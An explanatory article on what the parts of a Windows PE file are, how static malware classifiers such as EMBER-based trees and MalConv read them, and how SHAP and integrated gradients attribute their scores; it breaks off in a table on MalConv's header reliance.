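# What explanation methods show about static malware detectors

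## What does a static malware detector see in a file?

Static malware detection means sorting files into malicious and benign by their contents, without running them. Antivirus products long did this with signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts took from known malware. Many products now also use a classifier, a statistical model that engineers train on a large collection of labeled files and then use to score new ones. These detectors do well on tests, but it is harder to say how they arrive at a score. Researchers have therefore turned to explanation methods, which assign each part of a file a number for its share in the verdict. To interpret that number, one needs to know what the part is for and whether the detector receives it as input.

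Most of the research concerns Windows programs, which come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. This format covers ordinary programs (.exe), shared libraries (.dll) and drivers (.sys). A PE file starts with headers that describe it, followed by sections that hold the program's code and data. When a user starts the program, a part of Windows called the loader checks the headers, maps the sections into memory, looks up the library functions the program imports and jumps to the program's first instruction.

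### From the first byte to the last

The table lists the parts of a typical file in order. Its last column shows whether the loader acts on each part when it starts an ordinary program. This is a stricter test than whether Windows copies the part into memory, because Windows also copies header bytes that the loader ignores.

| Part | Contents | Does the loader act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A leftover MS-DOS program | On two values only |
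| Rich header | A record of the Microsoft build tools | No |
| COFF header | Processor type, number of sections, build time | Yes, for processor type and layout |
| Optional header | Entry point, memory layout, versions, checksum, pointer to the signature | On most layout fields; not on the checksum or signature of an ordinary program |
| Section table | Name, position, size and permissions of each section | Yes, apart from the names |
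| Sections | Code, data, imports, icons and other resources | Yes |
| Slack bytes | Filler between one section and the next | No |
| Overlay | Anything after the last section | No |

Much of the evidence for that column comes from *Lost in the Loader*, in which Nisi, Graziano and colleagues (2021) decompiled the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 and modeled the loaders' checks as formal constraints. They generated 172 files at the edges of what the models allow, and all of them ran on the matching version of Windows. They also tested 2,543 real programs, and every file that a model rejected failed to run.

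A PE file begins with a program for MS-DOS, the system that preceded Windows. The DOS header takes 64 bytes, and the standard header and stub together take 128, according to OSDev Wiki. On a machine without Windows, the stub prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". According to Matt Pietrek's tour of the format in MSDN Magazine, the only important values in the DOS header are the opening letters "MZ" and the offset of the real PE header. These fill six bytes, and the loader doesn't use the other 58.

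That offset skips over the next item, the Rich header. Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one executable, has written this block since the late 1990s, but Microsoft has never documented it. *Rich Headers* (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020) describes its contents as a list of build tools, each with a version number and a count of how often the project used it. A simple XOR cipher hides the list, and the key is also a checksum of the DOS header, the stub and the list itself. The paper reports a Rich header in 73.2% of roughly a million malicious files and in 94.2% of 120,000 clean ones. Some files lack it because their developers used other tools, such as Delphi or Go. Without those files, the shares rise to 83.3% and 98.5%. Poslušný and Kálnai attribute the remaining missing headers in the malware to deliberate removal and packing tools, among other causes.

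The COFF header and the optional header come next. Despite its name, the optional header is required for a Windows program to run. It holds the address of the first instruction, the amount of memory to reserve, and several version numbers. Nisi and colleagues found that the loader checks the subsystem version but not the required operating-system version, which can hold any value.

Two items in the optional header recur in explanation studies. One is the checksum, a number computed from the file's contents to reveal corruption. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, Windows validates it at load time only for drivers, libraries loaded at boot and libraries loaded into a critical system process. An ordinary program runs normally with a checksum of zero. According to Microsoft's *CheckSumMappedFile function (imagehlp.h)*, a linker computes the checksum only if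 the developer sets a specific switch.

The other is the pointer to the digital signature. The optional header ends in an array called the data directory, which locates the imports, exports, resources and other structures. One entry locates the publisher's certificates. According to LIEF's *PE Authenticode*, a tutorial for an open-source file parser, this entry holds a file offset rather than a memory address, so Windows need not map the signature into memory. A signature ties a file to a publisher and shows that nobody has altered the signed parts since signing. Those parts exclude the checksum, the directory entry and the certificates themselves, because signing changes them, as Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) sets out. A header flag can force a signature check at load, but it is off by default, according to Microsoft's */INTEGRITYCHECK (Require signature check)*. Unsigned programs therefore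 load normally, although unsigned kernel drivers on 64-bit machines do not.

The section table then lists each section's name, position, size and permissions. By convention, .text holds code and .data holds global variables, but these names are for human readers. The loader uses the positions, sizes and permissions, and Pietrek notes that a section called FOOBAR would work as well as .text.

Every section has to start at a multiple of a fixed alignment, typically 512 bytes. Code seldom ends exactly on such a boundary, so the linker fills the gap. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, call the filler slack bytes. In Pietrek's listing for KERNEL32.DLL, a core Windows library, the code section has 476,760 bytes of content and occupies 477,184 bytes on disk, which leaves 424 bytes of slack. Windows can load these bytes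 into memory along with the end of the section, but the program normally doesn't use them.

The overlay is whatever follows the last section of the file. The headers do not list it as part of the program, so the loader does not load it into memory. A running program can still open its own file and read the overlay, as installers often do. Microsoft's bulletin concerned signed installers that read a download address from the overlay, and attackers had changed that address without invalidating the signature. The signature is normally at the very end of the file, so by this definition it is also part of the overlay.

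### Three things called padding

Papers in this field use "padding" for three unlike things, sometimes for two of them in the same paper.

A neural network that reads raw bytes takes an input of fixed length. When a file is shorter than that, the software fills the empty positions with input padding, a special symbol that is not part of the file. The symbol is usually 256, which is outside the range of real bytes (0 to 255). Slack bytes are real bytes with ordinary values, often zero, that lie between sections. Appended bytes are also real, but they lie after the last section and form an overlay. Attackers add them to change a detector's score without changing the program itself, and papers on such attacks often call them padding bytes.

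If a 300 KB file goes into a network with a window of 1,024 KB, the last 724 KB of the input are input padding. If an attacker appends 100 KB to the file, those bytes replace the first 100 KB of input padding, and the slack bytes stay as they were. If the file is longer than the window, appended bytes never reach the network. A finding about "padding" can therefore concern the file's length (input padding), its compiler (slack bytes) or an attack (appended bytes).

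### Detectors with engineered features

Some detectors use features that experts choose. A program parses the file, measures these features and writes them into a fixed-length list called the feature vector, which is the classifier's only input. The common standard is the feature format of EMBER, a public dataset first released in 2018. BODMAS, a smaller dataset of malicious and benign Windows files from 2019 and 2020, uses the same format.

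*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest release, which covers more than 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as benign if no product flags it on a repeat scan at least 30 days later, and as malicious if at least five unrelated products do. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict the combined verdict of antivirus products. The release contains hashes, labels and feature vectors but not the files, which researchers have to get from VirusTotal.

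Some EMBER features can be computed without parsing the file format. These include how often each byte value occurs, how many readable strings the file contains, and the entropy of different stretches of the file. Entropy measures randomness, and for bytes it runs from 0 (all identical) to 8 (indistinguishable from noise). Other groups cover the file's size, the COFF and optional headers, the sections with their sizes and entropies, and the imported and exported functions. Because the number of possible names is unlimited and the feature vector has a fixed length, EMBER uses the hashing trick, in which a formula assigns each name to one of a limited number of slots. Unrelated names can share a slot, which makes a score harder to explain.

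Version 3 of the format, which came with EMBER2024, lengthens the vector from 2,381 numbers to 2,568. Joyce and colleagues list five new categories:

- every field of the DOS header;
- the entries of the Rich header;
- the signature, including the number of certificates, whether the signer vouches for itself, and the gap between the signing date and the build date;
- the name, size and address of each data directory;
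- 88 warnings and errors that a parsing library can raise on a malformed file.

Much of this material plays no part in loading an ordinary program, but the designers included it because it can help separate malicious files from benign ones. For instance, malicious files often fail to parse cleanly after someone has modified them. The sample record that Joyce and colleagues print also contains the checksum and the overlay's size and entropy.

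The usual classifier for these vectors is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of threshold tests, such as whether the entropy of the code section exceeds 7, and ends in a number. The file's score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Joyce and colleagues trained 500 rounds of trees, with 64 end points per tree, on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12. Their PE model reached an ROC AUC of 0.9982, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

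### Detectors that read raw bytes

In the other family of detectors, a neural network learns its own features from the file's bytes instead of using features chosen by an expert. It takes the bytes in order, with no information about where a header ends or a section begins. Edward Raff and colleagues introduced the best-known example, MalConv, in 2017. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) describes how MalConv works.

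The software first cuts longer files to 2 MB and fills shorter ones up to that length with the padding symbol. A widely used public version, trained on EMBER, uses a length of 1 MB. An embedding layer then replaces each byte with eight numbers that the network learns in training. The reason for this step is that byte values work more like names than quantities. Byte 116, for example, is a conditional jump at the start of an instruction and the letter "t" in a string. The numerical distance between two values doesn't reliably show how similar their meanings are.

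Next comes a gated convolution. A convolution slides a set of pattern detectors, called filters, along the file. MalConv runs two of them side by side, one for the signal and one for a gate between 0 and 1 that lets the signal through or suppresses it. Global max-pooling then keeps only the strongest gated response of each filter anywhere in the file. For filter $k$, with signal $u_{k,t}$ and gate input $v_{k,t}$ at position $t$, the result is

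$$z_k = \max_t \; u_{k,t}\,\sigma(v_{k,t}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A final layer turns the values $z_k$ into a probability, and the verdict is "malware" from 0.5 upwards. The pooling step discards positions, so two strong patterns count the same whether they stand side by side or a megabyte apart.

*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) studies a deeper design. The network represents each byte as ten numbers and passes them through five convolutional layers, with pooling after each. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 bytes wide. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones over longer stretches, so the network can respond to how patterns are arranged as well as whether they are present. The tradeoff is a window of only 100 KB. The best of the three versions trained reached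 an ROC AUC of 0.98 on 16.55 million files newer than its training data. Perasso and colleagues, who compare this network with MalConv, call it BBDNN.

The network can use only the bytes inside its input window. In Pietrek's KERNEL32.DLL, the code starts 1,024 bytes into the file, so a window covering the first 100 KB contains all the headers and about a fifth of the code. The input leaves out the rest of the file, including any overlay.

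### Packing

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory at run time. A static detector receives the routine and a block of near-random bytes, while the program's original code stays hidden. Entropy goes up, and the list of imported functions often shrinks to the few that the routine needs. Legitimate developers also pack software, to save space or deter copying, and both they and criminals use commercial tools such as Themida and VMProtect. In EMBER2024, 99,235 files carry a tag for a known packer, led by UPX with 31,101. That is about 6% of the malicious files, and probably an undercount, because the tags depend on antivirus products naming the packer. Poslušný and Kálnai found that Themida, VMProtect and Enigma Protector transform a program's code and data beyond recognition but preserve its original Rich header. Some malware packers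 insert a Rich header of their own, and a few have copied the one from explorer.exe, the Windows desktop program.

### What a test score leaves open

A part of the file that the loader ignores can still help a classifier. On Poslušný and Kálnai's figures, a rule that calls a file malicious whenever it lacks a Rich header, and benign otherwise, would catch 26.8% of the malware and wrongly flag 5.8% of the clean files. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rule is too inaccurate to deploy, but a training algorithm that uses whatever helps separate malware from clean files is likely to pick up this cue and combine it with similar ones.

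The same fact about a file also leaves traces in several places. The choice of build tools shows in the Rich header, in the linker version in the optional header and in the section names, since Borland's linker for years wrote CODE and DATA where Microsoft's wrote .text and .data. Two models could use different traces and get the same test scores by classifying the same files correctly. If malware authors then began to forge Rich headers, a model that relied on those headers might fail.

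Testing on newer files, as Joyce and colleagues and Coull and Gardner both do, helps catch a model that has memorised its training set. It is much less useful for catching a model that relies on build habits, because habits that separate malicious from benign files in September mostly still do so in November. A harder test can expose a weakness. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product caught at first. On the PE files among them, the PE model's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how many alarms are correct as detection rises, drops from 0.9983 to 0.6354. Part of that drop comes from class imbalance, since this test has fewer than 5,000 malicious files and 270,000 benign ones. Even when the model does fail, the result doesn't show whether the error came from a header field, the imports or the entropy of a section. Coull and Gardner started from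 a similar problem, that nobody could say what earlier byte-based networks had learned, despite reported accuracy above 0.96. Answering that question requires attribution methods, which trace individual scores back to individual features or bytes.

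## How do SHAP and integrated gradients divide credit among features or bytes?

An attribution is a number that represents one feature's or byte's contribution to one prediction. Each file gets 2,568 attributions if the model uses EMBER's latest feature format, and about a million if the model is a network with a 1 MB window. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues count a positive attribution as support for whichever label the model chose. For Coull and Gardner, and for Demetrio and colleagues, positive always means "towards malware" and negative "towards benign".

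Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which is short for Shapley additive explanations. "Additive" means that the attributions add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's score for file $x$, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the score of a reference. If a file scores 0.9 and the reference scores 0.2, the attributions add up to the difference, 0.7. Integrated gradients, the other main method in malware research, is also additive. The two methods can still divide the same 0.7 differently, and the analyst chooses the reference for both.

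### One prediction or many

Each attribution explains a single score, so to describe a detector as a whole, researchers compute attributions for many files and combine them, usually by averaging the magnitude of each feature's attribution. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that this average mixes up how often a feature matters with how much. A feature that adds 0.5 to the score of one file in a hundred and nothing to the others has the same average, 0.005, as a feature that moves every score by 0.005. They propose plotting one dot per file, so that rare large effects show up as a long tail.

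Averaging signed attributions can hide even more. If a header field adds 0.4 to the score of every malicious file and subtracts 0.4 from the score of every benign one, its average attribution over a balanced dataset is zero, even though it affects the score of every file.

Another kind of summary divides up the model's accuracy instead of its scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes one such method, SAGE, which measures how much each feature reduces the model's error across a dataset. A feature can change scores a lot without making them more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues also applied SHAP to a model's errors, in a test on hospital data where they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but its start was visible in the share of the error that SHAP assigned to one of the rooms.

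### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP applies this rule with features as the participants and the detector's score as the proceeds.

A detector with two features, high entropy and a missing signature, might output 0.2 with neither feature available, 0.6 with only the entropy, 0.3 with only the signature status and 0.9 with both. If the entropy is added first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6 and is credited with 0.4, and the signature status is then credited with 0.3. If the signature status is added first, it is credited with 0.1 and the entropy with 0.6. Each feature's Shapley value is its average credit over both orders, which is 0.5 for the entropy and 0.2 for the signature status. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with both features and the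 score with neither.

For $d$ features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ available. The bracket is how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions equal one half.

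The same result follows from four conditions that Shapley set for dividing credit. A feature that adds nothing gets nothing, interchangeable features get equal credit, the credits add up to the total, and the credits for a sum of games are the sums of the credits for each game. In the example, the entropy alone adds 0.4, the signature alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.2. The first three conditions assign the 0.4 to the entropy, the 0.1 to the signature, and half of the 0.2 to each. The fourth allows these pieces to be added, which gives the entropy 0.5 and the signature 0.2. Any set of outputs breaks down into such pieces, so no other rule meets all four conditions.

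A single number per feature doesn't show the joint effect separately. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, do so in a square table. In the example, the diagonal cells hold the features' individual effects, 0.4 and 0.1, and each of the other two cells holds 0.1, half of the joint effect.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution doesn't fall. These guarantees hold for a given $v$, but they don't determine which $v$ to use.

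### What it means for a feature to be missing

A detector built on EMBER features needs all of its inputs, and nobody can leave the entropy blank. The value function $v$ is the rule for filling the gaps. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common versions:

- The single-reference version takes the missing values from one fixed reference input.
- The interventional version takes them from a sample of other files, the background data, and averages the resulting scores: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
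- The conditional version averages only over files that match the known features: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Suppose that only a file's entropy is known, and that it is 7.9, which is typical of packed files. The number of imported functions is missing. The interventional rule draws that number from any background file, including unpacked programs with hundreds of imports, so it scores some combinations that rarely or never occur. The conditional rule draws it from files with similar entropy, most of which import few functions. This keeps the combinations realistic, but entropy then also gets credit for what it implies about the imports. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. When features are dependent, the conditional rule can credit one that the model never uses.

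The name "SHAP" alone doesn't identify which version a study used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, then approximate them by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the interventional rule.

SHAP attributions also depend on the background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, its weight times its difference from the background average. Suppose each unit of entropy adds 0.1 to the score and a packed file has an entropy of 7.5. If the background is ordinary programs with an average entropy of 6.0, entropy gets an attribution of 0.15. If the background is other packed programs with an average of 7.5, it gets 0, even though the model and the file are the same.

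In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) list what an analyst must specify before SHAP values for a Windows file have a definite meaning. The list includes the background data, the rule for missing features, which features or groups count as players, and how an "absent" player translates back into real inputs. For example, the analyst could treat each of the 256 entries in a byte histogram as a separate player, or the whole histogram as one.

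### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula requires the output for every group of features, and $d$ features form $2^d$ groups. Sarpong and Commey give the practical limit as roughly 20 features, which form about a million groups. For thousands of features, analysts need an approximation or a shortcut.

KernelSHAP is an approximation that works with any model. It switches random groups of features on and off, records the outputs, and fits a linear formula to them by weighted regression. The weight of a group with $|z|$ available features is

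$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

With four features, a group of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a group of two gets 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, so the regression has to match those two outputs exactly. In the two-feature example, it must start at 0.2 and distribute 0.7. Adding each feature alone raises the output by 0.4 and 0.1, which together fall 0.2 short of 0.7. The two single-feature groups have equal weight, so the best fit splits the shortfall equally and gives credits of 0.5 and 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always returns the Shapley values if it includes every group. If it uses only a sample of groups, the result is an estimate that varies from run to run.

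It can also be slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods of this kind would take almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance explanations for a medical dataset of 10,745 hospital visits with 333 features.

TreeSHAP is an alternative that works only on decision trees but computes SHAP values exactly. Each path through a tree uses few features, so TreeSHAP can track all the feature groups in a single pass. The work grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of end points per tree and $D$ the depth. For a model with 500 trees, 64 end points each and a depth of 10, that comes to 3.2 million, far less than the $2^{2568}$ possible feature groups.

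When a tree splits on an available feature, TreeSHAP by default follows the branch that matches the file's value. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training files that took it. This roughly approximates the conditional rule, with the training files as background. The software also offers the interventional rule, with a background set the analyst chooses. The two settings give different values when features are correlated.

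An older heuristic for trees, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. Lundberg and colleagues found that it gives too little credit to tests near the top of a tree. If a tree raises an alarm only when several conditions all hold, each condition is equally necessary, but the Saabas method favours those tested last. Averaging over all orders, as SHAP does, removes that bias.

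### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach because one can compute their gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an input changes slightly. The gradient by itself is a poor measure of an input's credit. For example, a detector with one input $z$ might have the score $f(z) = \min(1, 2z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. At $z = 1$ the gradient is 0, so $z$ would get no credit, although the whole score depends on it.

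A detector's gradients shrink as it becomes more confident. If the network ends in a sigmoid function, the slope at that last step is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the output. The slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. The gradient for every feature or byte is multiplied by this slope.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along the way from a reference input, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

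$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the file. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1, and the attribution is also 1.

The software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With five points, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 points, it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the right total, and Perasso and colleagues used 50 for both of their malware networks.

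Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by three properties in particular, because they found no experiment that could tell a bad explanation from a bad model.

Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get some credit. A feature that never affects the score must get none. The plain gradient violates the first part, as the flat function shows.

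Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Integrated gradients meets this condition because it uses only gradients of the overall function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP as meeting it. TreeSHAP's default setting is an exception because it uses file counts stored inside the trees. Two sets of trees with identical outputs can store different counts and so get different attributions.

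Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. The proof takes one line. By the chain rule, the rate at which the score changes along the path is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness lets the analyst check the arithmetic. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores between the input and the baseline, the calculation needs more points along the path. Passing this check doesn't confirm that the credit is divided correctly, because any smooth path from baseline to input gives the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles and values.

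With a single baseline, the Shapley value averages over many other paths, each of which switches one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. The results can differ sharply, as they do for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is always the smaller value on the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

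They also argued for gradients on practical grounds. Following a single Shapley path requires one run of the network per input. If every byte of a 1 MB file is an input, a single path takes over a million runs, whereas integrated gradients takes 50 gradient computations in total.

### From numbers to bytes

Because byte values work like names, a "slightly larger" byte 116 does not exist, and bytes have no useful gradient. The numbers that the embedding layer puts in their place do have gradients, so the explanation starts after the embedding. If $e_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th number for the byte at position $t$, and $e'_{t,k}$ is its counterpart in the baseline, the attribution of the byte is

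$$a_t = \sum_k (e_{t,k} - e'_{t,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{t,k}}\,d\alpha.$$

Coull and Gardner sum the attributions of the numbers that represent each byte. Demetrio and colleagues instead take the mean over the eight numbers MalConv uses per byte. This keeps the ranking of the bytes the same but shrinks the total to an eighth. If a file scores 0.95 and the baseline scores zero, the byte attributions add up to about 0.12. With either method, positive and negative attributions within a single byte can cancel out.

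Only 257 points are valid at each position, one for each byte value and one for the padding symbol, and the straight line passes between them. The point halfway between the padding symbol and byte 116 is a list of numbers that, barring coincidence, corresponds to no byte, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the whole input consists of such points. The network never received inputs like this in training, so its gradients there might only reflect how it happens to extrapolate. SHAP on engineered features has a related weakness because it combines values from different files, though each value on its own is real.

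MalConv's max-pooling complicates integrated gradients. At each point on the path from the baseline to the real file, gradients reach only the bytes that produce each filter's maximum response. These bytes can change along the path, so a byte's credit may come from a part of the path far from the real file.

### Baselines and GradientSHAP

A baseline should represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole score of the file being explained, but they warn that a low score is not enough. A malicious file that an attacker has altered to evade the detector also scores near zero, but if that file were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the attacker's changes.

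The choice of baseline can greatly change how integrated gradients divides credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. From $(1,0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, since $x_1$ is the same in the baseline and the input. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines.

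For MalConv, Demetrio and colleagues considered an empty file, which is an input made up entirely of the padding symbol, and a file full of zero bytes. The network gave the zero-filled file a 20% probability of being malware and the empty file practically none, so they chose the empty file. Perasso and colleagues followed them. (A zero byte is also not the same as a zero embedding, which is the usual baseline for text networks. The network learns an embedding for byte 0 as it does for any other byte.)

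The third option is to use many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average integrated gradients over a background dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of real inputs:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D},\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

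They call this expected gradients, and the SHAP software offers it as GradientSHAP. Each step draws one background input and a random point on the line between it and the input being explained, so each gradient contributes to both averages. Coull and Gardner drew 1,000 such samples per file from a background of 4,000 files, half of them malicious. Despite its name, GradientSHAP doesn't always approach the Shapley value. With $(0,0)$ as the only background input, it gives all the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ to $x_1$, as integrated gradients does.

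Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, the attribution is exactly zero wherever the file and the baseline hold the same value, even if the network depends heavily on that position. Erion and colleagues give the example of black pixels, which can never appear important when the baseline is a black image. The table applies the same reasoning to bytes.

| Baseline | Total that the bytes share | Positions that always get zero |
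|---|---|---|
| Empty file | The file's score, less a baseline score near zero | Input padding |
| Zero bytes throughout the window | The file's score minus 0.2, for MalConv | Every zero byte, including zero-filled slack bytes |
| Real files (GradientSHAP) | The file's score minus the average background score | Bytes that match every background file, such as the opening "MZ" |

Integrated gradients gives no credit to bytes that match the baseline, so a study with a zero-filled baseline could never find that a network relies on zero-filled slack bytes. With an empty file as the baseline, those bytes can get credit, but part of it may only reflect that the file has a byte where the baseline has padding. The letters "MZ", which don't help distinguish malware from benign software, can get credit against an empty file but none against real programs. GradientSHAP is better for finding what sets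 a file apart from other files, because integrated gradients from an empty file also credits what all files share.

The total credit also differs. If Coull and Gardner's network had perfectly classified its background files, half of them malicious, their average score would be 0.5, and the credit divided among the bytes of a file scoring 1 would total only 0.5.

### Adding bytes into regions

An analyst can do little with a list of a million byte attributions, so researchers add them up by header, section or some other region. Which region ranks highest can depend on how they add. Suppose region A has three bytes with attributions of +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, and region B has one byte with +0.2. Summing the signed values puts B first, with 0.2 against 0.1, while summing the absolute values puts A first, with 0.7 against 0.2.

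| Rule | Region A | Region B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | +0.1 | +0.2 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.7 | 0.2 | A |
| Sum of squares | 0.19 | 0.04 | A |
| Signed mean per byte | +0.03 | +0.2 | B |

The signed sum of a region's attributions measures its net contribution to the score and preserves completeness, since the regions still add up to the total. But strong positive and negative attributions can cancel, making a region look irrelevant. Summing absolute values avoids this, but also adds up small numerical errors that would otherwise tend to cancel. Summing squares gives the most weight to a few large values.

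A region's total attribution also depends on its size. KERNEL32.DLL has 476,760 bytes of code. If each of those bytes had an attribution of 0.000001, the code would total 0.48, while a 64-byte DOS header with 0.005 per byte would total only 0.32, even though each header byte would have 5,000 times the attribution of a code byte. XRAI, an image method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides each region's total by its area for this reason.

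Demetrio and colleagues add up the signed attributions in each part of the file, then divide each total by the sum of the totals' absolute values to get percentages. In the example, A gets 33% and B gets 67%. Coull and Gardner join neighbouring bytes with the same sign into segments and add up each segment. If region B directly followed region A, the last byte of A and the byte of B would form one segment across the border, worth +0.3.

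Analysts often add up SHAP values for engineered features by family, and they must also choose whether to let positive and negative values cancel. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) gives such totals for one EMBER file. The byte histogram has a positive impact of 4.0626 and a negative impact of −0.7448. Its reported "absolute impact" of 3.3178 is the size of the net effect, whereas the sum of the absolute values would be 4.8074. The choice matters more for comparing the data directories with the header fields, because their totals are close. The net effects are 1.57 and 1.36 in size, while the sums of absolute values are 1.60 and 1.58.

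These totals also exceed 1, so they can't be shares of a probability. They are probably in units of the model's raw score, which for boosted trees is usually the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a credit of 3.3 multiplies the odds of malware by about 27. How much this changes the probability depends on what the probability was before the credit was added.

### Other methods

Four other methods appear in the malware literature, and they often rank the features of the same file differently. LIME randomly switches off features of one file and fits a weighted linear model to the detector's resulting scores. KernelSHAP works the same way, but LIME weights the samples by a rule of thumb, so LIME's coefficients are generally not Shapley values and need not add up to the score.

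LEMNA, designed for security applications, replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of several, so it can approximate a decision boundary that curves near the file.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs, keeping the total constant. It needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it violates implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

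A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that an analyst trains to reproduce a detector's verdicts rather than the true labels. Its readable rules describe the detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, but they are informative only as far as the tree agrees with the detector.

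## What do raw-byte detectors rely on?

Raw-byte detectors have no named features, so researchers trace a score back to positions in the file and look up what those positions hold. Four studies published between 2017 and 2025 did this for MalConv, for the deeper network BBDNN, or for both. In all four, the headers matter far more than their small size would suggest. The studies disagree about how much the program's code matters, largely because they measured different regions and used different rules to add up each region's contribution to the score.

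### The first map of MalConv

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), who designed MalConv, made the first attempt to find out what a raw-byte detector relies on, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Each of MalConv's 128 filters reads the file in consecutive 500-byte blocks, and max-pooling keeps one block per filter. At most 128 of the about 4,200 blocks in a 2 MB file therefore determine the score. The researchers recorded these blocks for 224 files and used a parser to find which part of the file each one came from. They mapped the locations separately for the "malicious" and "benign" outputs.

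| Part of the file | Blocks on the "malicious" map | Blocks on the "benign" map |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 15,871 (60.5%) | 11,183 (58.0%) |
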